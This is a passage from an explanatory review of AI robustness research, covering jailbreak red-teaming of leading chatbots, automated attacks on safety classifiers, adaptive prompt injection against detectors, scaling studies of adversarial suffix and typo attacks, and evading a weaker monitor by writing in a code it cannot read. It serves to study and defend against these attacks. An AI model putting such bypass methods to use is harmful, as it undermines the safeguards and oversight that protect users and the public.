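The red team looked for a universal jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. Finding one for the later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

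The comparison covers only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the topics that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the Institute's red team, jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. The Institute attributes these differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and found little sign that more capable models are harder to break.

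Automated attacks have since become a greater threat. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a program that produces universal jailbreaks using only whether the filter blocked each input. The Institute believes this is the first automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has worked with the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the government testers found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve its filters.

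Later results still show large differences between companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story in The Indian Express, reports that the Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

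The cost of breaking a model differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found for less than an estimated $14,000. A dollar figure is easier to compare with a criminal's budget than a number of attempts, but $14,000 is only a lower bound for those two models, and nobody knows how much more it would take to break them.

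### Detectors for planted instructions

Some filters target a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The victim is usually the user, and the planted instructions may be for something that looks ordinary, so a list of forbidden topics doesn't help. A detector has to determine whether a piece of text contains instructions aimed at the model.

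Nasr and colleagues tested four such detectors as part of a study of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the 12 originally had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured against fixed collections of old attacks. The new attacks were adaptive: a program rewrote each injection repeatedly and received the detector's decision and confidence score after each attempt.

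More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% succeeded against the fourth detector, PIGuard. These figures apply to a determined attacker who has plenty of computing power and can see a score that a deployed product might hide. The team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all.

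People did at least as well as the automated search. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, who found hundreds of successful injections against the detectors. On a selection of cases from the wider study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. Counting the participants' results this way favours the humans.

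Hackett and colleagues also got past several commercial and open detectors in 2025. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that language models acting as judges could be led to approve content they should have blocked.

PIGuard's better result may come with a loss of usefulness. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested several detectors in front of the same open model and measured how often injections took control of it. A newer version of PromptGuard lowered that share from 48% to 21% without disrupting normal work, but gave little protection once the attacker adapted. PIGuard lowered it to 1%, but the model then completed only 58% as many ordinary tasks as before. Russinovich was comparing these detectors with his own defence, though the trade-off between security and usefulness is well known.

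Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using, because they are easy to add and they stop some careless or opportunistic attackers. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined suggest that many real attackers are like this.

### A filter that recorded no leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers hid three secrets, such as an access code, in a developer's instructions to a chatbot. A second language model then tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. An output filter let none of the secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

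But this filter only checked whether a reply contained text from the hidden instructions. The scoring used the same kind of match, so a reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI security company Swept AI, acknowledge this gap. Their result shows that exact matching stops exact copies, but this doesn't apply to a filter for weapons advice, which can't work from a list of every dangerous sentence.

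Even taken at face value, no leaks in 15,000 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate were 0.2 leaks per thousand attacks, a test of this size would still produce no leaks about 5% of the time. That rate is ten times the rate at which red teamers found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's older system, although the two tests counted different things.

The study also tested an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model acting as a classifier. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the filter had leaked a little information but protected the main secrets. In round 39 it leaked nearly everything, so a test that stopped after 25 rounds would have made it look much more secure.

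### How both results can be true

The Institute's finding that "every system fails" and Cunningham and colleagues' finding of "one weakness in 198,000 attempts" measure different things. The Institute counts a system as failing if experts find one universal jailbreak, however long it takes them, while Cunningham and colleagues count weaknesses per attempt. Whether the figure looks alarming depends on the denominator, as it does with phishing pages and payments.

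As with phishing, repeated attempts can make up for a tiny success rate. If each attempt had an independent one in 198,000 chance of finding a serious weakness, a million attempts would have an over 99% chance of finding at least one. A program can make that many attempts if the company doesn't stop it.

Attackers also differ in skill. Participants in the reward scheme spent 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, which fell short of a universal jailbreak. The Institute's experts needed a little over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in the better defended of the two systems they tested. The ratio between these times means little because the systems and questions were different, but an average across all participants in a reward scheme is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do.

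The rate also measures only how hard a weakness is to discover. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, they and anyone they share it with can use it for most requests until the company fixes it. If a new one appears every 100 days and the company takes 10 days to fix it, people who hear of each one immediately have a working jailbreak about a tenth of the time. Halving the time to a fix would protect users as much as halving the number of discoveries.

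### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduces the newer filters, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The company now seems to doubt that its filters are good enough for its most capable models. In November 2026, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

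Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Only months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break.

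## Are larger language models harder to fool as classifiers?

Larger language models are harder to fool on some classification tasks but not on others. Size helps more reliably against ordinary typos and when developers train the model on adversarial examples. The comparisons in earlier sections couldn't settle the question. In some, the models differed in more than size, and in others, such as the comparison of Anthropic's filters in five sizes, the models faced a fixed set of attacks. A better test is to search for new attacks against each of many sizes of the same model.

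Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on two families of models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters when set up as classifiers. They were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little except size. The team also tested Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, in versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

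A language model normally computes a score for every token that could come next. For each of six tasks, the team made a classifier by replacing the model's last layer with one that scores only two classes, then training the model on 20,000 labelled examples. Two are everyday tasks, telling spam from legitimate email and favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. In another two, the model compares a pair of chatbot conversations and picks the more helpful one in the first task and the more harmless one in the second. The last two, which the team ran only on Pythia, are artificial tasks in which the model decides whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer.

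### Attacks that add a suffix

All three attacks in the study add a short string of tokens after the text. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and tries again, up to 1,280 times, until the label flips. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a white-box attack, starts with ten arbitrary tokens. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. On spam and film reviews, GCG ran for ten rounds, so it also tried 1,280 suffixes, but they were far better chosen than RandomToken's. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time and keeps the seven most damaging versions at each step.

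A suffix leaves the original text intact, but it isn't a small edit in the strict sense because the attacker can add any tokens, and the result usually looks like gibberish. The perturbation budget is the number of added tokens, so these attacks are more like Lowd and Meek's good words than a faint change in an image. The suffix should not change the true label. The two puzzles include instructions for the model to ignore whatever follows, and for the other tasks the team checked a random sample by hand.

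A platform could try to reject messages that end in improbable text. The team built such a filter, and BEAST's suffixes got past it on a random sample of inputs.

### Why accuracy before the attack matters

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on unaltered text, and this can look like resistance to attack. On film reviews, the smallest Pythia model was 86.1% accurate and the largest 95.5%. Suppose an attack flipped exactly a fifth of each model's correct answers:

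| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Percentage points lost | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |

The larger model looks stronger when measured by its accuracy under attack, but weaker when measured by how many points of accuracy it lost. The attack worked equally often on both models, and only the attack success rate shows this, so Howe and colleagues used that measure.

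Testing each model only on the inputs it got right doesn't make the comparison between sizes completely fair. A larger model gets more of the difficult inputs right, and those may be easier to flip. A weak model may also have been right by luck. On the harmlessness task, the smallest Pythia model was 59.4% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. The fairest comparisons are on tasks where every size does about equally well before the attack, such as spam detection, where the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%.

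### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Taken alone, this result would suggest that smaller models are easier to fool.

On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word-length puzzle. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 resisted somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no obvious trend on helpfulness. The other two attacks produced similarly mixed results.

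Chance explains some of the unevenness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an earlier account of the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues made classifiers from copies of Pythia models, with up to about a billion parameters, saved during the last 3% of their training. The copies were almost identical, but attack success varied widely between them. These random differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. A study that compares one small model with one large one can therefore easily misjudge which is harder to fool.

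The team also attacked versions of Qwen2.5 that answer questions, to see whether GCG could make them comply with harmful requests they had refused. Every increase in size made the model more resistant. But these versions had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it. The smallest version was also weaker before any attack, refusing only 55.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 98.1% for the largest.

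Larger models did more consistently increase the computation an attacker needed, because every attack has to run the model many times and each run of a larger model takes more computation. Attacks on larger Pythia models usually also took more rounds, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Howe and colleagues describe how success grows with effort by a simple formula. If *κ* is the computation spent on the attack and *ρ* is the attack success rate, then

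*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) = 10ᵇ × *κ*ᵃ

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. The left side is the odds of success, and *a* tells how quickly they improve. If *a* is 0.5, an attacker who spends 100 times as much multiplies the odds by ten, which would raise a 1% success rate to about 9%. Larger models often had a lower *a*, so extra effort gained the attacker less. Again there were exceptions. When BEAST attacked Pythia on spam, the larger models had the higher *a*.

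### What adversarial training adds

In practice, few developers would release an important classifier without some safety training. Howe and colleagues therefore trained their models on attacked examples, in repeated rounds:

1. They attacked 200 training examples with GCG, using the model as it then stood.
2. They added the attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
3. They drew 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the original training data.
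4. They trained the model on those 1,000 examples, saved a copy and started again.

The first round used 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones, and rounds from the fourth on used 800 attacked and 200 clean. Once the pool held more than 800 attacked examples, the team favoured recent ones and those that were hardest for the model. They also strengthened the attack during training, from 8 steps of GCG to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped causing mistakes.

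Adversarial training made models of every size harder to fool. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training for image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. The largest Pythia model is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, and the computation needed to train on an example is roughly proportional to size, so one round on the largest model takes as much computation as about 1,500 rounds on the smallest. The team ran five rounds on the largest model and 60 on the smallest, so the smallest was trained on 12 times as many new attacked examples and still needed far less computation.

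Which kind of efficiency matters depends on where the examples come from. If a program generates them, computation is the main constraint, and a small model may be the better choice. If expert red teamers write each one by hand, as in the tests of Anthropic's filters, a larger model that learns from fewer examples could be worth the extra computation.

Adversarial training improved small and large models at about the same rate, so large models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't widen it.

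### Attacks that weren't in the training

Models of every size that had trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, though a model that resists one attack may still fail against another. Size made no difference against BEAST beyond the robustness each model already had against GCG.

Size did help when Howe and colleagues inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. The larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while on some tasks the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Spam was an easier task, and even small models coped in some of the tests. When the tokens came at the beginning of the text, no size of model resisted reliably, though the team ran this test only once per model because it was expensive.

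This suggests that larger models learned a somewhat more general rule than "ignore strange words at the end", but not a very general one, which matters because a spammer can put the extra words anywhere.

The evidence is less clear when models are trained against a weaker attack than the one they later face. Howe and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on random suffixes helped only larger models resist GCG. In the 2025 study, small models benefited more, with attack success falling from above 95% to below 75%. The results may differ because the later test used 128 steps of GCG instead of ten, and a defence that seems general against a short search can fail against a longer one.

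### Does attack or defence gain more from extra computation?

Attackers and defenders can both use more computation, so Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time against the computation used for adversarial training. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line with a slope of 1 means that each time the defender doubles their computation, the attacker has to double theirs too.

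Every model's line had a slope below 1. If the slope is 0.5 and the defender uses 100 times as much compute for training, the attacker needs only ten times as much to keep the same success rate, because 100^0.5 = 10. If both sides use 100 times as much, the attacker's success rate rises. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so the same amount of defence compute forced the attacker to use more. Howe and colleagues think this could eventually favour the defender. Suppose, for example, that after *D* units of adversarial training an attack takes √*D* units of compute on a small model and 20√*D* on a large one. With 100 units of training, the attack takes 10 units on the small model and 200 on the large one. The slope is 0.5 in both cases, but on the large model the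 attack takes more compute than the defence until *D* reaches 400. Beyond that point the attack takes less, and the defender needs a still larger model to regain the advantage.

The prediction holds only if the trends continue at untested model sizes. It also assumes that the attacker searches for a suffix on the target model itself. An attacker who can develop a suffix on a small model and transfer it to the large one avoids most of the computation. On the other hand, an attacker who runs GCG on the target must repeat the search for each input, while the defender trains the model only once.

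### Optimised edits to letters and words

Many attackers edit the original text instead of adding a suffix. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model works as a classifier when it picks the better of two replies. The attacker edits the worse reply until it gets the higher score.

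The three models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and had about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They were trained on 26 million pairs of replies, none of them attacked as far as Tamber and colleagues know. The team used 100 questions, each with one good reply and three bad ones, and kept only questions that every model they evaluated had answered correctly before the attack. This controls for clean accuracy more strictly than an attack success rate does, because every model is tested on the same inputs.

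For each bad reply, a program took up to 512 steps to search for edits that would fool the classifier, testing 256 versions at each step. One attack inserted, deleted and swapped letters and words. Another used the gradient to pick new tokens. In the third, a language model proposed words that fit the context, which kept the text more readable.

| Model size | Letter and word edits | Gradient-guided tokens | Plausible word swaps |
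|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool in all three attacks, and the largest did about as badly as the smallest. The number of steps needed followed the same pattern. For letter and word edits, attacks took an average of 198 steps on the smallest model, 347 on the mid-sized one and 215 on the largest, with failed attacks counted as 512.

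In a separate test, the team inserted an unrelated sentence into the good reply. This rarely raised the reply's score, but it did so more often with larger models: 0.46% of the time for the smallest, 0.56% for the middle one and 2.01% for the largest.

Three models are too few to show that size has no effect. Almost identical copies of Pythia differed in robustness, so the middle model might have come out of training unusually robust by chance. But the results contradict the claim that a larger model from the same family will be harder to fool.

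The attack search was also far more thorough than most. Tamber and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two versions of a search model, one ordinary and one trained on attacked text. A weaker attack search fooled the ordinary version 72% of the time and the trained one 9% of the time. With the full attack search, the rates rose to almost 100% and 78%. The trained version still did better, but most of its apparent security came from the attack stopping early. A more thorough attack search could also shrink a gap between a small and a large model.

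Evidence that size helps is slightly stronger for synonym attacks. Howe and colleagues cite *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which found some improvement with size under a word-substitution attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) compared three classifiers under optimised word substitutions. Successful attacks that changed only one to three words were most common against BiLSTM, an older and simpler design, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order reversed for attacks that changed four or more words, because the stronger models took more changes to fool. These three models differ in design and training as well as size, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

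### Random typos

Most studies that compare many model sizes use typos or similar changes that are not optimised to fool the model. Their results indicate how well a classifier handles text from careless users, but they are weak evidence of how well it resists spammers.

Within a family, larger models usually do better on this kind of test. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to text in several languages at a rate of 10%. The small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their original performance and the large ones lost 3.7%. Measuring the loss as a percentage matters because the larger models also started higher.

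*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested models on typos that people had made. In the mT5 family, the smallest model (300 million parameters) was the most vulnerable and the largest (13 billion) the least. But the mT5 models lost 2.27% on average, less than the larger Falcon (3.67%) and BLOOM (4.27%) models. The paper suggests that mT5 did better mainly because it was trained on more text.

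*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without typos, so every model started at 100% accuracy. As the number of misspelt tokens rose to 16, all the models made more mistakes, but the larger ones stayed more accurate.

The benefit may stop at some size. *FLUKE* (2025) made 11 kinds of change to mathematical word problems and gave them to three sizes of Llama 3.1. This isn't a classification task, but it covers an unusually wide range of sizes. Lower scores are better:

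| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 11 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

These figures show hardly any gains beyond 70 billion parameters, though the paper describes them as diminishing. The largest model did worse than the middle one on seven kinds of change, better on two and the same on two. Some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance. Negation remained difficult at every size, as it was for Perspective when Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to insults.

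Other studies found no steady relationship between size and robustness. *LANTERN* (2026) tested several open models on multiple-choice questions and concluded that robustness depends on the model and the dataset, with no clear correlation with size. Larger models may have had a slight advantage against small changes to letters. A few models scored slightly higher on some altered questions than on the originals, so small differences in these tests can be noise.

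*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) describes the closest of these tests to a deployed classifier. The 41 models it tested had to work out what a user wanted from a short message, without any training on the task. Writing everything in lower case made no difference to any of the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, and removing punctuation made almost none. Typos reduced accuracy the most, by amounts that varied greatly between models. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many percentage points as Qwen2.5-7B. The two models are about the same size, so other differences in their design or training must explain whatever part of the gap isn't due to chance in the test's single set of random typos.

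Measuring accuracy on clean inputs therefore can't replace testing robustness. A company that chose the most accurate model in that comparison would have ended up with one that performs poorly on text with typing errors.

### More capable chatbots

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so researchers often use capability as a stand-in. The UK AI Security Institute compared leading systems' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public red-teaming contest succeeded against them. The relationship was very weak, with a straight-line fit to GPQA scores accounting for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097).

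This is an imperfect test of size, because the companies' uneven work on safeguards could hide a strong effect. But it is good evidence for a buyer, who has to choose between finished systems and can't assume that the most capable one is the safest. The Institute adds that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it. The attacker can write in a language or code that the main model understands but the monitor doesn't.

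Earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were generally harder for red teams to break. According to Howe and colleagues, the correlation was weak, and three model sizes were too few to show a clear trend. Some later work found the opposite. In a 2024 comparison by Ren and colleagues, models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak tests. Attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour also often work better on larger models, which can read longer prompts.

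### Longer reasoning

Instead of building a larger model, a developer can also use more computation per answer by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They gave the models no adversarial training for the tests.

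Many of the tests were deliberately artificial, to make it clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, where the attacker tried to make it answer 42. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero. Instructions planted on a web page also stopped working in most settings.

Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was vague. An attacking program could usually rewrite a harmful request so innocently that answering it no longer clearly broke the policy. Moderation classifiers face the same problem, because many of the posts they see are borderline.

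Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human red teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

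Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs gives only modest protection against one who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same chance of success, those averages would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4.4% at the highest. In 50 attempts, an attacker would then succeed at least once about 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest. The averages are also rough, because the team collected only 20 successful prompts at each level.

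Attackers may be able to interfere with the models' reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that shortened it, which made o1-mini in particular easier to fool. But an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop early. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in the earlier study.

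The benefit reversed when attackers could read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure if the forbidden material appeared anywhere in the intermediate steps, even if the final answer was safe. With R1-Qwen-14B, resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. In their explanation, each token has a chance *p* of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, so a text of *L* tokens has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ of revealing something. With *p* at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

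The more favourable results are relevant to a fraud detector or moderation filter that returns only a label, because its reasoning is hidden. But Wu and colleagues took their attacks from existing collections and didn't adapt them to each model or length of reasoning. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks.

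## Are larger image models harder to fool?

Larger image models usually cope better with colour shifts, overlaid patterns and other visible changes that haven't been optimised to fool them. Size alone seems to give almost no protection against small optimised changes. Adversarial training protects against these and works somewhat better on larger models, but by one estimate each further percentage point or two of robust accuracy takes about ten times as much computation.

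### Visible changes

The broadest comparison comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, who tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to sort pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes. The tests covered six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
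- circles laid over the picture at four strengths, modelled on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots;
- a more varied set of geometric masks;
- new backgrounds, made by cutting out the main object and pasting it onto black or patterned noise;
- 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and bad weather;
- paintings, sketches and embroidery of the same kinds of object in place of photographs.

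For each model, the team averaged the attack success rates for the six kinds of change. It then fitted a line to the results, where *N* is the number of parameters:

average success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀ *N*

The formula gives about 42% for a model with 25 million parameters (log₁₀ *N* = 7.40) and about 20% for one with 1.1 billion (log₁₀ *N* = 9.04). Each tenfold increase in size lowers the predicted success rate by 13.4 percentage points. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue beyond that size.

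Individual models lie well away from the line. The most robust was DINOv2-G, the largest of four DINOv2 models from Meta. With 1.14 billion parameters, it had an average success rate of 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts. The whole family did better than predicted:

| Model | Parameters | Formula | Measured average | Heaviest circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 42.7% | 32.6% | 95.0% |
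| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 34.9% | 22.1% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 27.6% | 12.6% | 43.6% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 19.9% | 10.3% | 26.6% |

All four models learned from the same 142 million images, so differences in training data can't explain the fall from 32.6% to 10.3%. This comparison is the study's best evidence that size itself helps. The fall is about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, almost exactly the slope of the formula.

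Larger size brought hardly any benefit in another pair of models, ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-32, which also shared their training data. They have 88 million and 307 million parameters. On average, attacks succeeded against them 40.8% and 39.7% of the time, although the formula predicts a gap of about seven points. The largest model in the study, PaliGemma, did no better than DINOv2-S, which has less than a hundredth of its parameters. The changes fooled PaliGemma 32% of the time, while the formula predicts 14%. PaliGemma joins an image model to a language model, so many of its parameters may do little to help it recognise pictures.

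### Separating size from training data

Developers tend to train larger models on more images. Among the 36 models, the correlation between model size and the number of training images was 0.59, so a formula that includes only size may give it credit for the effect of the data. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together, with *D* as the number of training images:

average success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀ *D* − 12.53 × log₁₀ *N*

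When the fit includes both model size and the number of training images, ten times as many parameters lowers the attack success rate by 12.5 points, while ten times as many images lowers it by only half a point. When the team fitted the number of images alone, a tenfold increase appeared to lower the rate by 3.2 points. Most of that apparent benefit probably came from model size, because developers had trained larger models on the larger collections.

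This formula includes the number of images but not their content. SigLIP-B has 203 million parameters and learned from 22 billion web images. Artworks fooled it 8.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for DINOv2-G, which is more than five times its size. This is probably because very large web collections already contain some paintings and sketches. Training can also help without any change in model size. Extra training on a larger set of labelled images reduced the average success rate of attacks on one 86-million-parameter model from 25.4% to 20.1%.

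The formula also leaves out the model's design, and newer designs are often larger. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than scale. Size has a large effect in their own second formula, but models scatter so widely around it that a buyer couldn't tell from size alone which of two models is more robust.

### What kind of attack this was

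Many of these changes were large, but the team applied the same masks and corruptions to every model and did not search for the version that would do the most damage on each picture. The results therefore measure how models handle unusual pictures more than how they withstand a determined attacker. They still matter in practice, because the phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied relied on similarly crude tricks.

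The average also understates how easily every model can be fooled, since an attacker can choose the change that works best. For all four DINOv2 models, that was the heaviest set of circles, which fooled DINOv2-G 26.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% on average. SigLIP2-SO400, which is almost exactly the same size as DINOv2-G, gave a wrong answer on 65.9% of the same pictures.

People have much less trouble with such masks. Six volunteers sorted masked pictures into ten easy classes and got 93% right at the heaviest setting of one of the most damaging masks. ResNet50, an older model with 26 million parameters, got 26%. A copy of ResNet50 trained on masked pictures got 87%, about the same as DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The training also helped with masks of other shapes, but much less with masks in new colours.

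### Small changes found by a search

The results for the same family of models are very different when the attacker can follow the gradient. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2 models with full access to their parameters. They changed each colour value by at most 3/255, less than half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Two of the three attacks cut the small model's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs from 94.9% to zero, and the third cut it to 0.4%.

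The researchers compared three model sizes on retrieval, a task related to classification, in which the system finds other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the system looks for pictures with similar lists. The attacker tries to make the altered picture's list as different as possible from the original's. The score, called mean average precision, is 100 if every correct photograph ranks ahead of every wrong one.

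The team also tried a defence called dithering, which comes from printing. A program rounds each colour value in the picture to one of a few levels, here three, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. The picture looks grainy but stays recognisable, and much of the attacker's careful pattern is lost. These are the scores under the strongest of the three attacks:

| | Small (21 million) | Base (86 million) | Large (300 million) |
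|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 84.5 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| No defence, attacked | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Dithering, no attack | 77.1 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Dithering, attacked | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.9 |

Without the defence, all three models failed almost completely. With it, the large model did as well under attack as it normally does on clean pictures, while the small one lost more than 12 points.

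However, the attacks in the table did not account for the dithering. Belousov and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which took the rounding into account, but reported results only for the small model. Its retrieval score fell from 72.0 to 67.6, and its classification accuracy from 75.2% to 69.3%. Blurring the dithered picture reduced the loss in accuracy to about two points.

This test doesn't show whether the large model would keep its advantage against an adaptive attack. Dithering has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to substitute an approximate one, and a poor approximation can make a defence look stronger than it is. One version of the adaptive attack worked so badly that the undefended model still classified 91.6% of the resulting pictures correctly.

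### Why both findings can be true

A model can become much better at handling random noise and still be fooled by a tiny, deliberately chosen change to any picture. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for some classifiers, random noise must be about √*n* times as large as a chosen change to fool the model, where *n* is the number of values in the input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so the factor is nearly 390. If a larger model withstands three times as much random noise as a smaller one, an attacker may need a change three times as large, but it will still be tiny.

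Whether a test reveals a difference in robustness depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change the image. Suppose the smallest change that fools a small model is 0.5/255 and the smallest that fools a large one is 1.5/255. An attack with a limit of 3/255 fools both models every time, while one with a limit of 1/255 fools only the small model. Belousov and colleagues used a single limit at which every undefended model failed, so the large model could be slightly more robust without the test showing it.

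The limit on how much an attacker may change an image can affect whether models benefit from more computation per answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that read both pictures and text. A model with only light adversarial training benefited little from the extra computation until the researchers reduced this limit, called the perturbation budget, to 16/255. At that budget, even models with no adversarial training benefited somewhat.

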